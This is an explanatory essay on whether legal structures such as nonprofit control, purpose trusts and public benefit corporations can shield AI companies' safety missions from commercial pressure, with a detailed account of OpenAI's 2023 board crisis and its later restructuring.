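# Whether corporate structure can protect an AI company's safety mission from commercial pressure

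## The question, the legal forms and the rival answers

A company's corporate structure determines who owns it, who appoints its directors and whose interests those directors must serve. Most developers of advanced AI use the standard arrangement, in which investors own the shares and elect the board. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a safety index of AI companies, lists Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Google DeepMind simply as for-profit companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are structured differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of its for-profit business. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has given a trust the power to elect a majority of its board, and the trustees hold no financial stake in the company.

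Both companies cite their missions to explain these arrangements. OpenAI's stated aim is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) trace both structures to the theory that a company seeking only profit will make unsafe choices whenever they bring in more money.

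In theory, a lab that postpones a dangerous model bears all the losses from the delay, in sales and market position, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. An externality is an effect on outsiders that a company neither pays for nor earns from, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as "one giant negative externality". This mismatch remains even when founders are sincere, and founders may also leave, change their minds or need money. These problems explain the interest in a mission guardian, a person or body that holds power over a company to protect its purpose rather than its owners' returns.

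### How commercial pressure reaches a decision to delay

Suppose a company has a finished model and its safety staff want three more months of tests. Commercial pressure, the pull towards profit or speed, can affect the company's decision in several ways, and a corporate structure that blocks one of them may not block the others.

Investors have the most formal route. *Novel Corporate GovernanceStructures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how it works in companies that raise venture capital, which comes from funds that specialise in young, risky firms. The fund buys preferred shares, which carry more rights than the common shares of founders and staff, and insists on board seats. Directors hire and fire senior managers and approve the budget, so a chief executive who delays too often can lose the job. If the company runs short of money and has to sell new shares at a lower price, the new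 investors may also demand a new board. A person who orders three months of tests is therefore most at risk just before a funding round. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that venture funds also count on one or two enormous successes to pay for many failures. This gives them a reason to prefer the bolder plan.

An investor without votes can still have power over a company if it controls something the company needs every day. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised, because Microsoft paid in instalments and mostly in cloud computing credits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

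Customers put pressure on a company's safety work without meaning to. Fan and Nguyen date the race among AI startups from the launch of ChatGPT, which more than a hundred million people signed up for in its first two months. A company with that many users has to ship releases and keep servers running, which takes engineers and computing power that its safety research also needs. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team charged with keeping future superhuman systems under control, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He was well placed to judge, though his statement is a departing insider's opinion rather than a measurement.

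Pressure also comes from competitors, who gain three months on the company that waits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that for-profit rivals can promise investors higher returns and engineers higher pay, so a cautious lab has to become more like its rivals to keep its funding and staff. Competition differs from the other routes because even a lab that shuts out every internal pressure cannot stop a rival from releasing an equally dangerous model the following week.

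A buyer who plans to cancel a company's safety tests can afford to pay more for the company than one who would keep them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue, in a theory they call amoral drift, that boards therefore shed costly commitments in advance. A buyer can also hire the company's workforce instead of buying its shares. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft promised a job to every OpenAI employee, and nearly all of them then signed a letter threatening to accept.

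Founders seem to have guarded least against commercial pressure from staff who hold shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" when they own a large claim on future profits and the company cannot do without them. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so a holding worth $1 million at the old price would have fetched about $2.8 million. An employee with such a holding loses money when a release is delayed and, unlike a fund manager, can leave with the company's know-how. Money may not be the only motive. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that even engineers who worry about AI risk are drawn to wherever the most advanced work is being done.

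### Fiduciary duty and three of the four forms

Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty to serve the company, its owners or a stated purpose loyally and carefully. They must not put their own gain first, and they must inform themselves properly before making decisions. Under the business judgment rule, American courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. The legal forms that AI companies use differ in whom or what the duty serves, who can sue over a breach, and who picks the directors.

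Directors of an ordinary Delaware company, the usual choice for American startups, must seek to "maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term" for stockholders, according to a court quoted in Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). They may consider customers, staff or the public only as a means to that end. The long-term standard still gives them considerable discretion. A board can delay a model because an accident would ruin the company's reputation, and hardly any court would object. Directors have less discretion when control of the company is for sale. Under the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 case, they must then pursue the best price reasonably available, regardless of a bidder's plans for the safety team.

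A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose, any surplus goes back into that purpose, and the sitting board normally chooses its own successors. As a rule, only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of those duties. But a nonprofit cannot sell shares, and advanced AI costs billions of dollars to develop. OpenAI therefore set up for-profit companies under a nonprofit parent, sold investors stakes in them, and left the final say with the nonprofit board. It also capped investors' profits at up to a hundred times their investment. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such caps do much. Large technology companies often invest for early access to technology and talent, which a profit cap does not limit. And an owner with little more to gain has less reason to accept stricter safety standards, which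 mean giving up value today for the company's future.

The purpose trust is the least familiar of the forms. In a normal trust, someone (the settlor) gives property to a trustee to manage for named people, who can sue if the trustee cheats or neglects them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of people, so it has no beneficiaries to sue the trustee, and the settlor has to appoint an enforcer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors through a special class of share, is a purpose trust. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds this curious. Stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they seem unlikely to sue trustees who approve something profitable and unsafe.

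### The Delaware public benefit corporation

The remaining form is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names one or more specific public benefits. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025, under the name OpenAI Group PBC. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board that strongly favors stockholders is hard to challenge if it can show that it considered the other two.

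Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so someone harmed by an unsafe model cannot sue them for failing to balance that benefit against profit. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or together, can do so. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%. At a valuation of $80 billion, 2% comes to $1.6 billion, so a much smaller investor could sue an AI lab once it went public. The OpenAI Foundation, whose stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, easily meets the threshold, but a mission guardian with the right to elect directors and only a small holding of stock would not.

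Directors have a strong defence even when a plaintiff gets into court. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

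The Delaware Court of Chancery first considered what this means for a sale of control in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies, was running out of cash. Two of its lenders offered a rescue loan that they could convert into shares at $2.25 each, although investors had last paid $15.50. Conversion would have raised the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%, and the loan terms also let them name a majority of the board. Other stockholders sued the directors who had approved the deal, arguing that they had not looked hard enough for a better offer. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He held that directors of a PBC have no duty to seek the best price, because that duty cannot coexist with their duty to balance competing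 interests. He also noted that the plaintiffs had complained only about price and had not alleged that the directors ignored students or the company's mission. He left open whether courts might apply a looser form of close scrutiny to such sales.

The ruling removes one obstacle for an AI company, because it lets the board of a PBC reject the highest bidder if that bidder would gut the safety work. The board may also accept that bidder, provided it first weighs the harm to that work. In this case, the statute protected directors who had just handed control to two creditors.

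A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware used to require a supermajority vote of stockholders to give up the status, and it gave dissenters appraisal rights, the right to have a court set a fair price for their shares. According to Cooley, the state abolished both rules in 2020. A company can now leave the status through an ordinary charter amendment, approved by the board and a majority of the voting stock, unless its own documents set a stricter rule.

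Elon Musk's company xAI adopted and dropped benefit corporation status within about a year, under Nevada rather than Delaware law. By the Future of Life Institute's account, xAI incorporated as a standard for-profit company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation in April, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it, but continued to describe itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in a lawsuit against OpenAI from November 2024 until at least May 2025. In a spring 2025 article, Fan and Nguyen, two scholars of startup law, still analysed xAI as one of three AI startups with novel governance. They had evidently seen no sign of the change, which suggests that outsiders can expect little notice. It is not publicly known why xAI dropped the status or whether doing so affected any safety decision.

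### Three answers

McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that structure can bind a company. They have little faith in benefit status, which they call a "fig leaf" because a company can use the public as a pretext while it pursues profit, and a statement of purpose will not stop it. In their view, when safety and profit conflict, the outcome depends on who can appoint, remove and sue the people who decide. Shareholders hold these powers in an ordinary company and in a plain PBC. If a nonprofit board or a trust holds them instead, directors can choose safety without fearing for their seats, and so they will sometimes choose it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein cite businesses owned by Danish and other European foundations, which by most studies perform about as well financially as ordinary companies. The evidence on their social conduct is more limited but points in the same direction.

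They attach several caveats to this. A board that answers to nobody can drift or be wrong, with no one to correct it. For-profit rivals may outspend the company. Regulators may relax because the structure looks reassuring. In 2024, they considered the question still open for the mixed structures of OpenAI and Anthropic in particular.

The opposing view is that no structural engineering can hold together a team that disagrees about the mission. *Amoral Drift* and Weiss both come near it, but neither states it in that strong form, so what follows is a reconstruction from their materials:

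1. Most of what an AI lab is worth lies in its researchers and in computing power that other companies supply.
2. A guardian's legal powers extend to the company. It can dismiss a chief executive or veto a release, but it cannot make anybody come to work.
3. If enough of the staff reject the guardian's reading of the mission, and have somewhere else to go, then using the power empties the company.
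4. A guardian that foresees this will give way, and one that does not foresee it will preside over a shell.

So the guardian's power is real only while nobody seriously disagrees with it, which is when it has no work to do.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* supplies most of the first three premises but attributes the problem to pay. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic "solved for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders while giving shares to staff and suppliers. A problem with pay might be fixable, and the chapter discusses two possible remedies: shares that vest only if the company meets safety goals, and debt that turns into equity, at the owners' expense, if the founders abandon the mission. It expects difficulties with both, because safety is hard to score, the worst harms may surface long after a three-year vesting period, and few investors want to buy such debt. Under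 the strong form, these remedies would not help, because people who sincerely think the guardian is mistaken would leave even on a flat salary.

The strong form of the argument seems to prove too much. Shareholders cannot force engineers to work either, yet shareholder-run companies often survive bitter disagreements. A defender could answer that staff who own shares want roughly what the shareholders want, so mass walkouts against an ordinary board are rare, whereas a mission guardian exists to say no to both groups at once. That is plausible, but the argument then rests on financial interests rather than disagreement. The outcome in a given case would depend partly on whether a rival is ready to hire the whole team. It would also depend on whether the guardian would rather see the company fail than release something dangerous, because a threat to wreck the company has no force against a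 guardian who accepts that result.

Others think special structures are unnecessary because safety comes from ordinary governance: a conventional board, committees, procedures and safety staff, with no body above the owners. Weiss develops the case against special structures in detail. Directors of an ordinary company may already put safety first if they can plausibly link it to long-term value, and courts rarely interfere. Lawsuits against directors of venture-backed startups are also rare, because investors there guard their reputations. Shareholders who want a veto over dangerous releases can write one into a normal charter. An independent trustee helps when people see a danger but prefer the money. When people fail to see the danger, a trustee may make things worse, because trustees usually know less about the product than the engineers do. Unusual structures also put off investors and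 recruits, which a few famous labs can withstand but the typical startup cannot.

Weiss asks policymakers to look at who really holds power in each company, and does not claim that ordinary governance is enough. Fan and Nguyen propose that company law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board, which suggests they have limited confidence that companies would set up a strong one voluntarily.

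Weiss agrees with McDonnell and Rozenshtein that the law lets an ordinary board favour safety. Much of their disagreement is about whether boards have a motive to do so. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that boards mostly will not favour safety, because the habits and rewards of corporate life all push them towards profit, and legal permission protects no one if boards have no reason to use it.

Caputo (2024), a legal researcher at Oxford, argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that protecting safety depends on staffing as well as corporate structure. At the time, OpenAI had a Preparedness Team that tested models for dangerous abilities. It reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, and nothing protected them from removal. The board was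 therefore supposed to check the chief executive using information from the chief executive's own appointees. Caputo would have the board ratify those appointments, protect the members from dismissal and pay for their work from a separate fund, much as American law shields the Federal Reserve from the president. He would also keep the nonprofit board or trust, because safety staff are easy to override without a powerful body behind them. If he is right, a company that relies on structure or staffing alone should expect that safeguard to fail.

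### Three tests

These arguments go wrong, where they do, at different points, and it helps to put three separate questions to each company.

*Does the guardian hold the power?* The answer depends mostly on the documents that set out who appoints and removes directors, who can veto what, and who can change the rules. The power to change the rules is easy to miss. Anthropic's arrangement includes what the company calls a failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders alter the trust's rights without the trustees' consent (a supermajority override). How much power the trustees keep depends on the size of that majority and on who owns the votes. Benefit status alone fails this test because it creates no guardian, and the same shareholders still elect the board.

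A guardian with the power to intervene will use it only if it learns of the danger in time, as Caputo points out, and is willing to accept the losses that acting may bring. Weiss argues that even trustees whose interests exactly match the public's may yield to investors if the company would otherwise fail. The evidence is hard to interpret, because a guardian that has never objected may be satisfied, uninformed or afraid. Outsiders can tell these apart only from decisions in which the company gave something up for safety, and companies do not always disclose those.

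*Does using the power serve the mission?* A guardian with full legal power and the courage to use it can still do harm. It may misjudge the technology. After the OpenAI crisis, commentators in INSEAD Knowledge, a business-school magazine, wrote that no group of six people has the range of competence to decide how fast and how safely AI should develop, and that industry bodies or governments should make such decisions. A guardian may also judge the danger correctly but choose the wrong remedy. If a veto sends the whole research team to a less careful competitor, the public is worse off than if the model had been released. Three months of extra tests achieve little if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime.

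## OpenAI to 2023: a nonprofit board dismisses the chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the strongest legal power that a body protecting a company's mission can have, and used it, so the episode is a test of how effective that power is when staff and investors oppose its use.

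Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Most of the people involved testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and few were disinterested. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and former chief scientist who first took his complaints about Altman to other directors, said his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief in 2023, has since co-founded an AI startup. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

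### The founders' quarrel over money and control

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, hoping donations would pay for its research. Musk supplied most of the early money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein recount that donations fell short and that the search for other funds led to a quarrel over who would be in charge.

Altman and Musk both wanted to be chief executive. Altman testified that Musk sought more and more control and repeatedly proposed that his car company Tesla absorb OpenAI (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Altman said, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. Sutskever testified that he had admired Musk but found his push for a controlling stake "aggressive". In journal entries quoted by Big Technology's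 *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Brockman doubted that the founders wanted to give Musk control of artificial general intelligence, but he also listed in Musk's favor his fame, resources and good sense of what to work on.

Musk gave a different account in his testimony. He said that he knew about early talks on a for-profit company and that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He also told the jury that AI had to stay out of the hands of anyone trying to make money from it. OpenAI responded that Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI while he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

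Musk left the board in February 2018. Altman claimed that Musk had lost faith in the project. In an email shown in court, Musk predicted that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to Google's DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His departure exposed a weakness in the plain nonprofit structure. OpenAI had no owners, but it depended on one donor, who could bargain for control because he could stop donating.

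### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board, and moved most of its staff there. According to OpenAI (2019), investors and employees became limited partners, who have a claim on profits but do not run the business.

Each limited partner's return was capped at a level agreed in advance, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. In the example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after that stake had returned $1 billion. Until then, the nonprofit would receive nothing from the stake. If it returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

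Later investors had different limits. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated each one separately, and quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". At nine times, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune (2019) what Microsoft's limit was. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-fold limit by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it about every four years.

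The cap therefore determined who would get an enormous windfall. It did little to reduce commercial pressure until investors reached it, because up to that point they gained as much from each extra dollar of profit as ordinary shareholders would.

The voting rules addressed that pressure more directly. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those directors could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed documents that opened with a warning in a large purple box that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter came before their returns, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI could license its technology to fund the research but would refuse any licence that went against the mission.

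These rules applied to directors' votes and investors' legal claims but gave the board no leverage over employees, whom OpenAI had wanted to attract with "startup-like equity". The company grew from about 100 employees in March 2019 to about 770 in November 2023.

### Six directors

Three directors left in 2023: Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd. Of the six who remained, Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

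On paper, the board was very powerful. It appointed the chief executive and chose its own members. No shareholder could vote it out, and even Microsoft had no seat on it. OpenAI's bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice.

The board's ability to act against Altman depended on who happened to be on it. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his questioning by lawyers in October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The three departures changed that, and also reduced the votes needed from five on a board of nine to four on a board of six.

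Four out of six is also the smallest possible majority, and this one was fragile. In October 2023 Toner, one of the four, had co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She told an interviewer that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever, another of the four, thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and acknowledged that he had at one point supported her removal.

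The three independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever sent it to the directors using a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

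### From 17 to 22 November

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call minutes before it took effect, and Microsoft also received hardly any notice. The board said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). Murati became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned the same day, as did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

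Over the weekend, staff received a message saying Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, business, safety, security or privacy. According to Fortune (2023), it attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communications". Investors soon pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

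The directors also explored a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

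At a meeting after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

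On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. Murati wanted them both back. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Even Shear, who had no part in the dispute, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

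On Monday, Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow them. The same day, OpenAI staff threatened in a letter to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Eventually, 745 of 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a three-person board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal to stay. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats then, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. He testified that he came back at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer put it to him that he had demanded the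 old board's exit and had vetted its replacement with Nadella's approval.

After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still had the votes to keep Altman out, because the removal of Altman and Brockman had left a board of four. But if the staff who threatened to quit had done so, those three directors would have been in charge of about 25 people.

### Whether safety was the reason

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers as a special committee, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The firm attributed the dismissal to a collapse of trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate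 removal". This phrase means only that the board did not have to remove him, though Fortune (2024) took it to mean that the board should not have done so.

OpenAI released no full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions. Both members of the committee had joined the board through the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he had been too far removed from the process to judge the investigation. Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable.

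At the trial, Toner again denied that the dismissal had a single cause. She cited a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's honesty and candour, and his resistance to oversight. In a fuller passage quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she also cited his manipulation of board processes and complaints that two senior managers had made to the board.

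Some of the examples did concern safety. Toner found out about the release of ChatGPT only because an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release it had not been told about. Murati claimed that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release.

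Sutskever had included that last example in his memo on Murati's word. Under questioning, he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against one. Murati's 2026 testimony is better evidence than the memo because she was describing a conversation she had taken part in, but Altman disputes the general charge. He said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the affair to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

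McCauley's testimony comes closest to reconciling these accounts. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had believed that OpenAI's structure could resist investors, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023 the directors doubted what the chief executive was telling them, and she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher. On this account, the directors voted as they did because they no longer trusted the information they would need to recognise an unsafe product later, which is consistent with WilmerHale's finding that no unsafe product prompted the vote.

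David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, took a similar view of a board's duty. He said that if Altman had released a model without review and misled others about it, a board could not accept that, even if the model later proved safe. His opinion depends on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume.

Calling the dismissal a safety decision would still be an overstatement. The directors were concerned about the chief executive's candour, which matters a great deal to a board responsible for safety but would also matter to the board of an ordinary company. They didn't stop a release or order a test, and they gave the staff no safety reason that anyone could assess.

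### Four explanations of the defeat

The legal structure was strong enough that nobody could overrule the directors. Altman's dismissal took effect immediately, no court or shareholder vote reversed it, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. The structure's weakness was in things the legal documents didn't cover. The board controlled the company, but Microsoft supplied the computing power and was ready to employ the whole staff. McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe that many of the best researchers would have followed Altman had he stayed at Microsoft. The directors also had no dependable source of information about the company apart from the executives they were supposed to oversee.

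Others blame the board's preparation, and much evidence supports them. WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable without warning important parties, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had never checked the memo's claims with several of the people named in it, and said that doing so had not occurred to him. He had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way". Taylor thought the old board had acted in good faith but told reporters that it had not anticipated the instability, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

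The directors had some reason to hurry, because a proper inquiry might have alerted Altman, and losing a single vote would have ended the attempt to remove him. They also had a reason to stay silent. Drawing on reporting in The Wall Street Journal, the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that the board was counting on Murati's support but felt unable to disclose how much of its information came from her.

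Poor preparation does not seem to have been the main cause, because the two executives who knew the evidence best, Murati and Sutskever, did not stand by the board. Murati thought Altman was "creating chaos" and at times deceiving her, but she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever testified that he signed the staff letter to save OpenAI from destruction. He did not say he had changed his mind about Altman's conduct. A better case might have won over some of the other signatories, who had heard almost nothing, but it would not have removed the fear of collapse that motivated Murati and Sutskever.

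Money can easily explain the scale of the revolt. Employees were weeks or months from selling shares at almost three times the valuation of early 2023, and the buyer wanted Altman back. If money was the motive, people with large holdings should have signed more readily than those with none, but there is no public breakdown of the signatures to check this against. Sutskever said that he was not worried about his equity that weekend, but his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth.

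Employees could also have signed the letter for other reasons. One who cared only about the mission might have signed to keep the research team together, and a frightened one might have signed because colleagues had. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Almost 97% of the workforce signed, so a signature is very weak evidence of any one person's motive.

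The remaining explanation, that OpenAI's people disagreed about the mission and no structure could have held them together, fits poorly with how employees responded. Although the company had been divided into camps for years, and Altman wrote of "tribes" within it in a 2019 email to staff, only about 25 employees did not sign the staff letter against the board. If this disagreement had decided the outcome, a sizeable group should have sided with the board, especially among the safety researchers. The clearest disagreement about the mission was between the executives and Toner, over whether OpenAI's survival was part of it.

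Her answer suggests that the threat to wreck the company did not sway her. But a board can protect the mission only if a majority of its members have that resolve. Sutskever did not, and the others agreed to a settlement while they still had the votes to refuse one. According to ABC7 News, Sutskever said in court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", a view that would lead anyone who held it to give up the structure to save the company.

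Of the four explanations, the board's lack of control over OpenAI's staff and computing power accounts for the most. Poor preparation made the revolt larger and faster than it had to be, but it is hard to see how 745 people could have credibly threatened to leave together without Microsoft's offer to hire them all.

### Who gained

Altman returned to the board in March 2024, when OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings. The employees' share sale went ahead. Microsoft obtained a nonvoting seat on the board, which it later gave up.

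The people who had worked on long-term safety fared worse. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team for controlling future superhuman systems, both left in May 2024, Leike with the complaint about "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that year. Late in 2024 it also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI and the danger that a few companies would control most of it. Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified for Musk's side that she was offered the chance to look for another job at OpenAI but saw none in which she could do the same work. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work, and that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they had replaced.

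These departures fit the view that the commercial side won in November 2023, but they don't prove it. Campbell had noticed the shift from research to products over several years, so it began before the board acted. Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. A firm can also close a team and continue its work elsewhere. In cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that developing commercial AI products took the kind of computing power OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, but she said the mission did not necessarily need it.

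Computing power would be a better measure than job titles of how much the company was willing to commit to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it never received that share, and Leike wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI made the promise in a public announcement, which gave the team no legal claim to the computing power.

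## OpenAI since 2023: conversion under two attorneys general

Less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. They reviewed the plan for about a year, and OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, while the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

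### The plan and its reversal

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new arrangement as a way to raise capital and to attract and keep talented people. At Musk's trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). These are reasons to offer investors ordinary shares, but they don't explain why the nonprofit also had to give up control. Investors may have wanted that because, in November 2023, a board with no duty to them nearly lost the company its staff in a weekend.

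Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news of the plan came out. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. She wanted the safety mission to come before the company's financial interests and the nonprofit to stay in control. She also wanted the nonprofit to be fairly compensated, because a charity that gives up valuable rights must receive something of similar value to use for its charitable purpose.

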